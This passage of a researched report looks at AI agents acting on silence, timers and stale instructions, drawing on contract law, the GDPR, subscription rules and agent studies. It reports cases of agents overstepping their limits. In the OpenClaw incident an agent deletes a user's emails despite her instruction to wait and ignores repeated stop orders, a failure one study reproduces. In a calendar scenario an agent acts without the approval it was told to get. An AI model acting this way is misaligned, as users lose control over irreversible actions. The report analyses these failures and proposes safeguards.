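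A user who knowingly turned on the timer has consented to its ordinary results in her own affairs, but not if she never knew it was there. Her consent alone need not determine who should be liable when the agent goes beyond what she permitted.

### Silence in contract law

In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an English case from 1862, Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. Felthouse wrote to John that if he heard no more about it, he would consider the horse his for £30 15s. John didn't reply, but he told his auctioneer, Bindley, to keep the horse out of a coming sale. Bindley sold it by mistake, and Felthouse sued him. The court held that Felthouse had never owned the horse, because John had not communicated any acceptance to him.

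John wanted to sell, so his uncle had read his silence correctly. The uncle still lost the case, because a buyer can't oblige someone to reply just by announcing that he will take silence as a yes.

US law starts from the same position. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, writes that a person who receives an offer generally has a right not to reply. Even when the offer declares that silence will count as agreement, Williston calls the silence ambiguous. There are exceptions, and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, lists three in section 69. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) explains them:

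- The person takes the benefit of services she could have turned down, knowing that the provider expected payment. She might watch a carpenter mend her porch, for example, and say nothing.
- The offer allows her to accept by silence, and she stays silent intending to accept.
- Because of previous dealings, it is reasonable to expect her to speak up if she doesn't want to accept.

Failing to object can also change the terms of a deal. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* describes a buyer who orders goods for one date, then hears from the seller in person that the goods will come a few days later. If the buyer doesn't object, he has agreed to the new date.

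The exception for intended silence resembles Simmons's account of tacit consent, but the exception for previous dealings doesn't depend on what the person intended. This second exception could bind a user whose agent handles her post. Suppose a supplier has sent her a renewal notice every spring for ten years, and she has always let the renewal go through without replying. If her agent now files the notice unread, the supplier may have a good argument that she accepted this year's terms too. But if an agent emails a new supplier to say it will treat a lower price as agreed unless it hears back by Friday, the supplier's silence usually won't count as acceptance.

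### Silence under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is stricter. Its recital 32, which activeMind.legal reproduces, states that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" should not constitute consent.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this approach on 1 October 2019 in a case that a German federation of consumer organisations had brought against Planet49, which ran an online prize draw. The sign-up page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies, and the court held that leaving it ticked was not valid consent. According to *Users must actively consent to cookies* (Etteldorf, 2019), the court required clear and unambiguous consent for the specific circumstances, from a user who had the necessary information.

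HSF Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity* (2019) reports that the court thought it "impossible" to establish objectively whether someone who left the box ticked had consented, since she might have ignored the message. An agent faces the same difficulty with an absent user. It could estimate how likely the user was to have noticed, but the court instead required the website visitor to act. That seems sensible when the action is a single click and the company gains if the visitor doesn't notice.

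The recital does accept "choosing technical settings" as a possible form of consent. A user who turns on a timer might therefore validly consent to a use of her data that the settings page explains clearly, but her later silence couldn't extend that consent to a new use. If the agent asks whether it may upload her messages to another company's service, she would not consent by letting a countdown run out. The company might have another legal ground, since the GDPR also permits, for example, uses of data necessary to perform a contract. But where it relies on consent, that consent has to come from the person whose data it is, so the user can't consent for everyone whose data is in her inbox.

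### Subscriptions that renew unless cancelled

US consumer law is more permissive about charging people who stay silent. A "negative option" is a term of sale that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance of an offer. Examples include book clubs that send the monthly choice unless the member declines it, subscriptions that renew automatically, and free trials that turn into paid plans. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), the dispute has always been over what sellers must disclose and how hard they may make it to cancel, and no one has seriously challenged the practice itself.

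The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule on negative options since 1973, but it covers only book-club-style plans, whose members must have at least ten days to turn down a selection. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) cites a 2024 staff estimate that only 25 sellers were subject to the rule. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 is a broader federal law that covers sales on the internet. Under the U.S. Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021), a seller must clearly disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

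In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule for negative options in all media. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before businesses had to comply in full, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC began again in March 2026 by asking for public comment. It reported that complaints had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

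The federal rule was still not back in force as of 19 November 2026, when Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner published *Leaving New York, Never Easy, But Now A Little Easier*. ROSCA and state laws still apply. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that roughly 30 states have taken their own action. New York City's rule took effect on 1 October. It requires an online way to cancel even for people who signed up in person, and a business that breaks the rule is liable for charges after the customer's first attempt to cancel. Mondaq's *NYC’s “Click To Cancel” Rule Is Now In Effect* reports fines of up to $3,500 per violation.

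Under ROSCA, silence can continue an arrangement that the customer expressly agreed to, but it can't start one. The same rule would be reasonable for an agent's timer, and it would exclude a timer that an update adds without telling the user. The notice periods are also far longer than any in a coding agent, even though a mistaken book purchase is usually easier to put right than a deployment of the wrong code. The period for book clubs is ten days, and Rijo reports that Visa requires merchants to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a free trial.

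These laws bind sellers, and they will be harder to apply as agents do more of the shopping. Suppose an agent with a $30 spending limit signs its user up for a free trial, and the trial turns into a paid plan while she is on holiday. The seller can show that the agent clicked to accept the terms. But the user never saw them, and it isn't obvious that her agent's click counts as her express informed consent.

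### How many people stay with the default

The best-known evidence on inaction comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan and instead enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. About 49% of employees hired in the year before the change took part, compared with 86% of those hired after it.

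If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 37 in every 100 employees would be in the plan under automatic enrolment but not when they had to sign up themselves. Those 37 make up about 43% of the 86 who were in the plan under automatic enrolment. The company couldn't have inferred from their silence that they would have signed up.

The default also affected how people saved. The company put 3% of pay into a low-risk money market fund unless employees chose something else. Many automatically enrolled employees kept both the rate and the fund, though few earlier employees had picked that combination. Some would probably have saved more if they had needed to choose a rate themselves.

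None of this makes automatic enrolment wrong. An employer has to choose some default for people who do nothing, and leaving them out of the plan is also a default. Some of the 37 may have wanted to save but never filled in the form, and anyone who objected could opt out. Defaults save effort in ordinary commerce too. Few people would want their electricity company to ask every month whether they still wanted power. The FTC accepts that negative options can bring substantial benefits. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* quotes one of the FTC's directors, Christopher Mufarrige, who says they can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions to services.

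But this defence depends on the default benefiting the people who follow it. An employer can justify automatic enrolment on the grounds that most employees need retirement savings, without claiming that each of them agreed. A company whose agent proceeds by default would need a similar argument about its users' interests, because the option to turn the default off isn't enough to justify it.

Users tend to keep cautious defaults too. Some Claude Code users who would be happier with a ten-minute timer will never turn it on, and will keep coming back to stalled jobs. If most users leave the setting alone, Anthropic will learn little about which timeout they prefer. Claude Code could instead ask each user to choose a timeout the first time a question holds up a long job, and give examples of what Claude might decide alone. Anthropic would learn more from the answers, which would also be express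 consent.

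## Instructions and permissions that go out of date

On Monday a user asks her agent to pay a supplier's $2,400 invoice on Friday. Her instruction is explicit, but the facts or her wishes may change before the agent acts on it.

Stale context is information that was true when the agent recorded it but no longer is. Stale authority is a permission the agent still acts on even though the person has withdrawn it or would no longer give it. Either can occur without the other. If the supplier moves to a new bank on Wednesday, the account details the agent recorded are out of date, but the user still wants the bill paid. If she instead decides on Wednesday to hold the money until the end of the month, the agent's record of the invoice is still correct, but the agent no longer has her permission to pay.

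An agent can fix stale context by looking up the new details, but to fix stale authority it has to find out what the user wants now. It can't infer this from its technical access, because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a stored credential such as a saved login can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. For example, a bank will accept a payment made through a saved login even if the user no longer wants to make it.

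### Checking on Monday and paying on Friday

Programmers have long known that a condition can change between the time a program checks it and the time the program acts on it. They call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, if a booking program checks that a seat is free, and another program takes the seat before the first can reserve it, the seat may be sold twice. The usual solution is to combine the check and the reservation into one step that nothing can interrupt. Where that isn't possible, the program can at least check again just before it acts.

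On Monday the agent might check that the invoice matches the order, that the bank details match the supplier's records, that the account holds enough money and that the user approves. On Friday it could repeat the first three checks seconds before paying. Checking that the user still approves is harder, because the agent can search for a message withdrawing the instruction but won't find one if the user told her accountant by phone.

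Even a gap of a few seconds can cause errors. Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by taking a screenshot, deciding what to do and then clicking or typing. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measured gaps between screenshot and action of 6.5 seconds on average on a desktop benchmark and about 4 to 15 seconds on Android. If a dialog box appears during the gap, the agent may click on the box instead of the button it saw. The paper calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid because the screen has changed.

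NightWatch is a small model that monitors the screen while the main agent thinks. The harness uses its readings to interrupt the agent when a dialog or new page appears, and to discard a click if its target has gone. The harness also wakes the agent once the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed wait. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, NightWatch raised the success rate of the larger of two agents from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks. On 100 desktop tasks, it cut wasted time by 53%, but the success rate barely changed. NightWatch addresses only stale context, since it can detect that a "Pay" button has moved but not that the user no longer wants to pay.

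### How quickly an instruction stops fitting

If there is a constant chance $c$ each week that an instruction stops fitting the user's wishes, the probability that it still fits after $n$ weeks is

$$(1-c)^n$$

If there is a 10% chance each week that an instruction stops fitting what the user wants, the probability that it still fits after eight weeks is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. If the agent places an order at the end of every week and nobody cancels the instruction, nearly three of the first eight orders would be unwanted on average. With a 1% weekly chance, the probability that the instruction still fits would be 0.92 after eight weeks and 0.59 after a year.

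The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the weekly chance is unlikely to be the same for every instruction. Suppose half of a user's instructions never go out of date and the other half have a 20% chance of doing so each week. The average chance in the first week is still 10%, but 58% of the instructions are still up to date after eight weeks. If the user confirms one then, there is an 86% chance that it will never go out of date, and only about a 3% chance that it will do so in the following week. An agent could therefore reasonably ask less often after each confirmation.

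### When the user changes her mind elsewhere

A user may tell the agent about a change, but the session that later acts may not receive the message. If she writes "hold all payments this week" in the main chat on Wednesday, a Friday job that starts in a fresh session would still pay unless the harness gave it that message.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, tested whether agents can update their plans when a user does tell them that her requirements have changed. In their simulated conversations, a user looks for a car, a home or tickets, and the agent sets a reminder to get back in touch when something suitable comes up. In the harder cases, the user changes her requirements after the agent's first follow-up, so the agent has to set a new reminder. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, completed 98% of the simple cases but only 72% of the harder ones. A smaller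 open model they had trained on similar conversations completed 85%.

There were only 54 harder cases, so the trained model's lead comes to seven cases. The simulated user also told the agent directly about each change, right after it had contacted her. Real users will often make changes harder to notice, for example by buying a car from a neighbour and forgetting that the agent is still looking for one.

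### What summaries leave out

An agent can also lose an instruction that the user has not withdrawn. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, many harnesses have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary, a process called compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Claude Code and Codex use it. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the agent continues the task without it.

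Compaction seems especially likely to drop restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. On a programming benchmark, compaction also dropped rules more often as it was repeated.

The same research found that forcing models with very long contexts to compact earlier barely changed their benchmark scores. In a benchmark task, the agent can usually reread what it needs from files, but a user's instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. A developer who looks only at task scores could therefore wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

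### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described the best-known case on X on 23 February 2026. She had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting emails without asking.

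Willison reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot on his weblog. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it to stop three times. It kept running commands, including one to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Press accounts do not entirely match Yue's posts. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. Yue did not claim this in the posts that Willison reproduces, and the command in the screenshot would have spared recent emails and those on the list. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the agent as saying afterwards that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

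According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed something but had not yet worked out what.

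When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act, it said yes and admitted violating the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the instruction and models often agree with an accusation.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held them until the current turn ended, but her posts don't show whether it did. An instruction to stop is of little use if the agent doesn't receive or obey it until it has finished.

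Yue had never given the agent permission to delete anything, so no permission had expired when it deleted the first emails. If her explanation is right, the agent had lost its record that she had not given permission, and it treated a request for suggestions as a task to carry out.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure in an experiment based on her case. The user asked the agent to suggest what to delete but not to act until told to, and at first the agent obeyed. Compaction then dropped the restriction and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. A user who says "continue" in this situation has no reason to suspect that the agent's instructions have changed.

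The same paper proposes extracting restrictions from the conversation and storing them separately from the summary. This seems better than relying on each new summary to include them, although the extractor could also miss a restriction. For something as serious as deleting email, an approval step in the harness would be safer still, because a summary can't remove it.

### TriggerBench: remembering a condition but not acting on it

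A restriction can also stay in the context but have no effect because the model doesn't notice when it applies. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,265 tasks. In a typical one, a user mentions that his cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says he has arrived. The model should remind him about the cello without being asked, whereas PM-Bench gave its agents explicit tasks.

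Models could usually recall the fact when asked. GPT-4o answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, with at least 98% accuracy in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But it gave the right reminder unprompted over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40% of the time in the longest. Similarly, an agent might pay for the goods on Friday even though it could repeat the user's remark that she is still waiting for them.

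Stronger models did much better while the matter was still open, but they often continued to give reminders after it had been settled:

| Model | Correct when the matter is still open | Correct when it is already resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 43.9% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that highly proactive models may have learned to remind people whether or not the matter is resolved. More reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause in GPT-5.2, since its score on resolved matters was about the same with and without reasoning. An unnecessary reminder about a cello wastes a few seconds of the user's time. An agent that can act as well as remind could make the same mistake and ask a customer for payment after they have already paid.

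On tasks like the cello example, GPT-4.1 gave the right reminder 57% of the time when the user only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user also asked it to warn him if he forgot something.

Searching a memory store for relevant facts generally worked less well than giving the model the whole conversation, because "I've arrived" shares almost no words with a remark about a cello. The exception was a system that kept important facts permanently in view, which supports keeping restrictions in view too. The conversations were artificial, though, and Zhang and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.2.

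### How well models judge the passage of time

To suspect that a record is stale, an agent has to know how old it is and how quickly that kind of information changes. A model has no direct sense of elapsed time, so it depends on timestamps, a clock, or clues in the conversation.

Early tests mostly asked models to estimate durations. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) had them compare how long two dialogues had lasted, with and without time cues, and found that larger models and those trained to reason were more accurate. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was nearly four times, perhaps because both had learned how long such work takes people. On longer agent tasks, estimates could instead be too short. GPT-4o estimated that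 it had spent 30 seconds on work that had taken ten minutes.

Newer agents can keep time much better when they have a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to work on each of 222 tasks for three different lengths of time:

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 |
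| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 |

Fable 5.1 took roughly as long as each task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times longer. Astra kept far closer to the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept.

The agents also had to estimate how long a finished run had taken. When the researchers removed time cues from the record, Sol's typical error grew fivefold, Astra's grew 2.5-fold and Fable's nearly doubled. This suggests the agents' accuracy depends heavily on time cues. An agent that resumes with only a summary of last week's conversation may not have those cues.

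A model that knows the current time may still not use it well. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on when to look something up again. A share price from an hour ago needs checking, while a published specification probably doesn't. People judged which response was better in each case, and the researchers kept only the cases where the judgement was clear. They scored each model by averaging how often it rechecked when people thought it should and how often it refrained when people thought it needn't, so guessing would score 50%.

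The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored more than 65% with them. Most models responded to timestamps by looking things up more often, whether or not it was necessary. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they were partly using the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time. A one-line reminder that time had passed barely helped. Detailed rules with examples helped a few of the stronger reasoning models, and further training greatly improved the small open models the researchers tried it on.

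Models released since then may do better, but a developer needn't depend on a model's judgement where a simple rule would do. For example, the harness could record when the agent last verified the supplier's bank details and block a payment if that was more than a day ago.

### Keeping future actions open to revision

Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, proposes that an agent treat each plan as provisional until it acts on it. In his main example, a user mentions that she has an interview the next day, and the assistant schedules a good-luck message for the morning. She then says the interview is off. An ordinary timer would still send the message, because nothing connects her update to the timer.

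Yang's design keeps pending actions in a queue. Whenever the user writes, the agent reviews the queue and can keep, postpone, replace or cancel each action separately. Each entry is either a message the agent has already written or a time reserved for deciding whether to say anything. Yang recommends reserving a time for anything far enough ahead that circumstances may change. In either case the agent has to reconsider the action when it comes due, and in his words "reaching a scheduled time does not itself authorize delivery."

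The model judges whether a message still makes sense, but ordinary software keeps time, tracks the order of events and gives final permission to send. If the user writes while the model is making a plan, the software can detect that the plan is based on an out-of-date version of the conversation. Users can also inspect and cancel pending messages.

Yang's approach to conversation would also suit the invoice. On Monday the agent would schedule a decision for Friday on whether to pay, and list what the payment depends on, such as the supplier's bank details and the user's wish to pay that week. If the user wrote on Wednesday that she wanted to save cash, the agent would reconsider the payment then. On Friday it would check the list again just before paying.

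This closes much of the gap between checking and acting, but the review depends on a model noticing that a remark about saving cash affects the invoice, and models often missed such connections in TriggerBench. The review also misses anything the user told only her accountant. For a large payment, the agent could ask her on Thursday, while she still has a day to reply. If she doesn't reply, paying on time is probably right unless a mistake would be very costly, because at a 10% weekly chance of lapsing, a four-day-old instruction still reflects what she wants with probability 0.94. After eight weeks the probability falls to 0.43, and the agent should hold the payment until she answers.

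## Messages nobody asked for

An agent that asks the user on Thursday whether to pay on Friday may save her money, but the question takes some of her attention, as does every alert, suggestion or check-in that an agent sends unprompted. One such message takes little, but an agent that wakes every half hour has many chances to send one.

### Reminders, suggestions and re-engagement messages

A reminder the user requested is the easiest message to justify. If she asks on Monday for a reminder on Thursday about her dentist appointment, she has already decided the interruption is worthwhile. The agent has to get the time right and notice if she has cancelled the appointment.

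Users also request some follow-ups, such as news of a suitable home for the house hunter in Shi and colleagues' tests. Some models were worse at staying silent when there was no such news. In simple cases, GPT-4.1 behaved correctly 94% of the time when a suitable option appeared but 85% of the time when none did, though some of those errors may have been in its internal records rather than in its messages.

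When an agent offers help because the user seems stuck, it is guessing both that she is stuck and that she would welcome help. Even if she is stuck, she may prefer to solve the problem herself.

A re-engagement message goes to a user because she has stopped using the product. If she hasn't opened a writing assistant for three days, it might send a message asking how her novel is going. She may be on holiday or may have given up on the novel. Her return would benefit the company whether or not it benefited her.

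Silence can also trigger a message that serves the user. Someone recovering from knee surgery might ask an agent to write if she goes two days without logging her exercises. The trigger therefore doesn't show whom a message is for, and how the company measures success is a better guide. A dentist reminder has worked if the user gets to the dentist, whether or not she opens the app, while a re-engagement message counts as a success if she opens the app, even if she does so to complain.

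### How many alerts are worth reading

Suppose an agent checks for urgent matters 48 times a day, as OpenClaw does by default, and raises a false alarm at 5% of the checks where nothing is urgent. One matter a week is urgent, and the agent catches 90% of those. That makes 336 checks a week, of which 335 should produce nothing, and 5% of 335 is about 17 needless messages. The share of messages worth having is

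$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 16.75} \approx 0.05$$

or about one in twenty. Neither error rate looks bad on its own. The trouble is that urgent matters are rare and the agent checks so often. For half of the messages to be worth having, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.27%.

| Set-up | Needless messages a week | Urgent matters caught | Messages worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 checks a day, 5% false alarms | 17 | 90% | 1 in 20 |
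| 24 checks a day, 5% false alarms | 8 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 48 checks a day, 1% false alarms | 3 | 70% | 1 in 6 |

The more cautious agent in the last row sends about 67 fewer needless messages than the agent in the first row for each additional urgent matter it misses. That is a good trade if the urgent matters are expiring discount codes, but not if they are burst pipes.

An agent's messages can be worth sending even if only one in twenty is useful. If reading a needless message takes the user a minute, each urgent matter the agent catches has to save her about 19 minutes, and a warning about a burst pipe easily does. But this assumes that she keeps reading. Suppose the agent catches 90% of urgent matters, but she learns that most alerts are about nothing and opens only half of them. She will then see 45% of the urgent matters, while the agent's records still show 90% as caught.

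The 5% rate is only an illustration, and real false alarms are unlikely to be independent. For example, the same harmless email might set off an alert at every check until she archives it. A harness can prevent these repeats by recording what the agent has already reported, which is easier than preventing 17 different mistakes.

### Programming assistants that step in after a pause

Programming is a convenient place to study suggestions, because the software can detect when someone types, runs code or does nothing. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built an assistant on GPT-4 that could send messages and edit code unprompted. It offered help after 30 seconds without activity, because a long pause might mean the programmer was stuck. If she ignored the offer, it waited 30 seconds longer the next time. It also reacted to events, such as the programmer running her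 code or pasting in several lines.

Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs. They used one assistant that only answered requests, one that could step in unasked, and one that could step in unasked and also showed its cursor and status in the editor. The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times. The students used 53% of these interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% disrupted them, meaning they stopped to look and found nothing helpful.

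Events were better cues for offering help than pauses. Participants engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed a multi-line paste and 67% of those that followed running the program. Participants who had been inactive for a while were often thinking hard, and they preferred to try on their own before asking for help. One participant welcomed help after running a program but disliked the assistant being "proactive because I'm idle".

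Participants found the proactive versions much more disruptive. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that only answered and 4.6 for the one that stepped in without showing its presence. The rating was 3.8 for the version with a visible cursor and status, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants took about 20 seconds to make sense of each response from a proactive assistant, compared with 35 seconds for the assistant that only answered. However, they didn't finish the programs significantly faster, so the abstract's claim that proactive agents increase efficiency needs some caution.

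Chen, Zhu and colleagues found a clearer gain in *Need Help?* (2024). They had 65 students spend 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, all built on GPT-4o. Two of the versions offered suggestions after five seconds of inactivity, at most once every 20 seconds. Participants passed 12% to 18% more tests with the three proactive versions than with the ordinary assistant.

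Part of this gain may come from access to the code rather than from timing. The proactive assistants could read the participant's code, whereas users of the ordinary one had to paste it in or describe it. One participant preferred the proactive version because "it had more context". A fairer comparison would give both assistants the code and let only one of them send messages unprompted.

The third version was more persistent. It waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offered five at a time instead of three, and its prompt contained less guidance. Only 47% of its users preferred it to the ordinary assistant, compared with 80% and 90% for the other two. But its users passed 12% more tests, about the same gain as with one of the more popular versions. A company that tracked only completed work would have missed the annoyance. Chen and colleagues changed all three features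 together, so the result doesn't show how much of the dislike came from how often the suggestions appeared.

The form of the suggestions may explain why students accepted them after five seconds in one study and resented them after 30 in the other. Chen and colleagues' assistant put one-line summaries in a side panel, which the user could expand or ignore, and dropped a suggestion if she started coding before it appeared. Pu and colleagues' assistant could change the code in front of her. Users will probably tolerate an agent misreading their pauses more often if its suggestions take no effort to ignore.

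In both studies, students worked on short, assigned tasks with models that are now old. Newer models would write better suggestions, but they would still have trouble telling from a motionless cursor whether someone was stuck. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants wanted to switch the suggestions on and off or change how often they came, which would leave the agent with less to guess.

### Preparing work now and delivering it later

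An agent doesn't have to deliver something as soon as it has thought of it. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, propose three principles for agents that act without a request:

- Task capability means working out what the user needs and doing it correctly.
- Temporal allocation means choosing when to work, given what computing power is free and when she needs the result.
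- Trust means keeping her justifiably confident in the agent, partly by going only as far as she wants it to. It might prepare material, suggest a change or make the change itself.

In one example, a researcher is running experiments at nine in the evening when her agent notices that a paper she is writing lacks some tests. Running the tests immediately would slow her experiments and distract her, so the agent waits until she is asleep to run them and presents the results the next day.

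Oh and colleagues had 30 students and professionals judge written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work 27% of the time, and help that the agent had prepared overnight 98% of the time, even when it needed correcting in the morning. That comparison overstates the harm of interruptions, because the competing help could also use up computing power that the person needed. In a better-controlled test, immediate help required ten minutes of review but didn't interfere with anything else. Participants still preferred the overnight version, but only 64% of the time.

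Other scenarios tested trust, including one in which a user tells an agent to get her approval before adding language lessons to her calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a lesson at a suitable time without asking and tells her afterwards. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after a switch like this and rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting the user's wishes. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants thought its last action was appropriate. People might react differently to an agent managing their own calendar, but the result suggests that a correct action doesn't make up for failing to ask.

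The researchers also tested 23 combinations of models and harnesses in simulated weeks of work. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for the work itself, 65 out of 100, but only 52% for doing urgent work first and putting off work that competed with the user's. Every other model scored below 20% on that measure. The models ran with reasoning switched off, although GPT-5.6 Sol still had substantial gaps with it on. AI judges rated trust fairly high even when an agent had gone further than the user wanted, so developers who rely on such judges could overlook the behaviour that annoys people most.

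Under this approach, the agent that sent the 17 needless alerts would collect anything that could wait into one morning summary and interrupt the user only for the rest. She would still read some useless items, but at a time she expected. However, the agent would have to judge what can wait, and the simulations suggest that most agents are bad at this.

### Companions that write first

People use companion chatbots as friends or romantic partners, so a companion can send a message unrelated to any task. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined 12 open-source projects, mainly comparing four companion systems with four assistants that have similar timers and memory. They read the code and prompts but didn't run the software, so their findings cover what developers specified, not how the agents behaved.

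The assistants generally needed a useful reason to message users, such as a reminder or a task they were tracking, while some companions did so for the sake of the relationship alone. Miru, a companion app, can send a light greeting after a long silence or an unanswered message, and its prompt suggests that a long absence may mean coldness. A user busy at work could receive more messages because she hasn't replied.

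Nearly all these projects have some way of holding back, but the strength of the limits varies:

| Limit | Project | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Holds notifications during quiet hours | Sentient, an assistant | Code |
| Stops writing after the user says goodbye | N.E.K.O, a companion | Code |
| Waits longer to offer another game after a refusal | N.E.K.O | Code |
| Makes similar suggestions less often after a refusal | Leon, an assistant | Code, once a model has decided that the reply was a refusal |
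| Doesn't repeat an offer the user has declined | GAIA, an assistant | An instruction to the model |
| Sends nothing on a given wake-up | dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions | The model, which has to write a special marker |

After a refusal, N.E.K.O imposes a longer cooldown, a set period during which the agent may not try again. Leon's wait depends on how a model interprets the user's words, and the model could read "maybe later" as a refusal or not. GAIA's limit holds only as long as the model follows its prompt. In dylan-heartbeat, if the model omits the marker for staying silent, the rest of its output goes to the user's phone. It would be safer to require a marker for sending a message, so that an omission led to silence.

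A user's control over messages also differs from the model's own decision to say nothing. In pulse, another companion, the user can set quiet hours or turn on a quiet mode by hand. Outside those times, a timer wakes the model, which may explore something, make something, write to the user or rest. If it rests three nights in a row, the user gets no messages, just as in quiet mode, but the model can still write at 3 a.m. on the fourth. When the model rests, pulse saves a short note about the quiet period for it to read later.

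A user's refusal can also stay on record. Miru records the user's responses to earlier messages in its notes on the relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that would show her those notes. A note that she seemed distant could affect how the companion treats her for months, even after a cooldown has ended.

Some people value an agent that acts on its own. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their AI companions, nine of whom considered theirs a romantic partner. One had set a timer to wake her companion. After one wake-up, it looked up a school she had once said she regretted not attending, and she was moved. "Waking him up was programmed", she said, but she thought he had chosen what to do. Feeling that a companion chose to act could also make it harder to ask it to stop, because turning down a "thinking of you" message, unlike dismissing an unhelpful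 reminder, may feel like rejecting someone. These women had sought out such relationships, so their reactions don't show how most people would feel about a chatbot that messages them first.

### Meta's follow-up messages

SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) summarises a July 2025 Business Insider report that Meta was training chatbots to message people first. The chatbots came from AI Studio, Meta's tool for making custom characters. The project, known as Omni, aimed to keep people coming back. A bot could refer to an earlier conversation or ask about a topic the user had discussed.

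The Decoder reports that a Meta bot could send a user one follow-up, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta confirmed the tests and said its bots stopped if the first follow-up got no reply. This is a better response to silence than Miru's, which is to send another greeting.

The limits are still fairly loose. Someone who asks a recipe bot about one dinner could easily send five messages in ten minutes and not expect to hear from it the next week. The reported limit also seems to apply to each bot separately. If so, a user who had tried six characters could receive six unrequested messages without any bot exceeding its limit.

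One argument for unprompted messages is that people often want someone to follow up. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes a description of the project as intended to "provide value for users". Shi and colleagues make a stronger case with the example of a house hunter who would be glad to hear that a suitable home had come up. But their users were simulated, so the tests don't show how often real people want such messages. Most participants in Chen and colleagues' study liked two of the proactive assistants, but they were in the middle of a task and hadn't stopped using the product.

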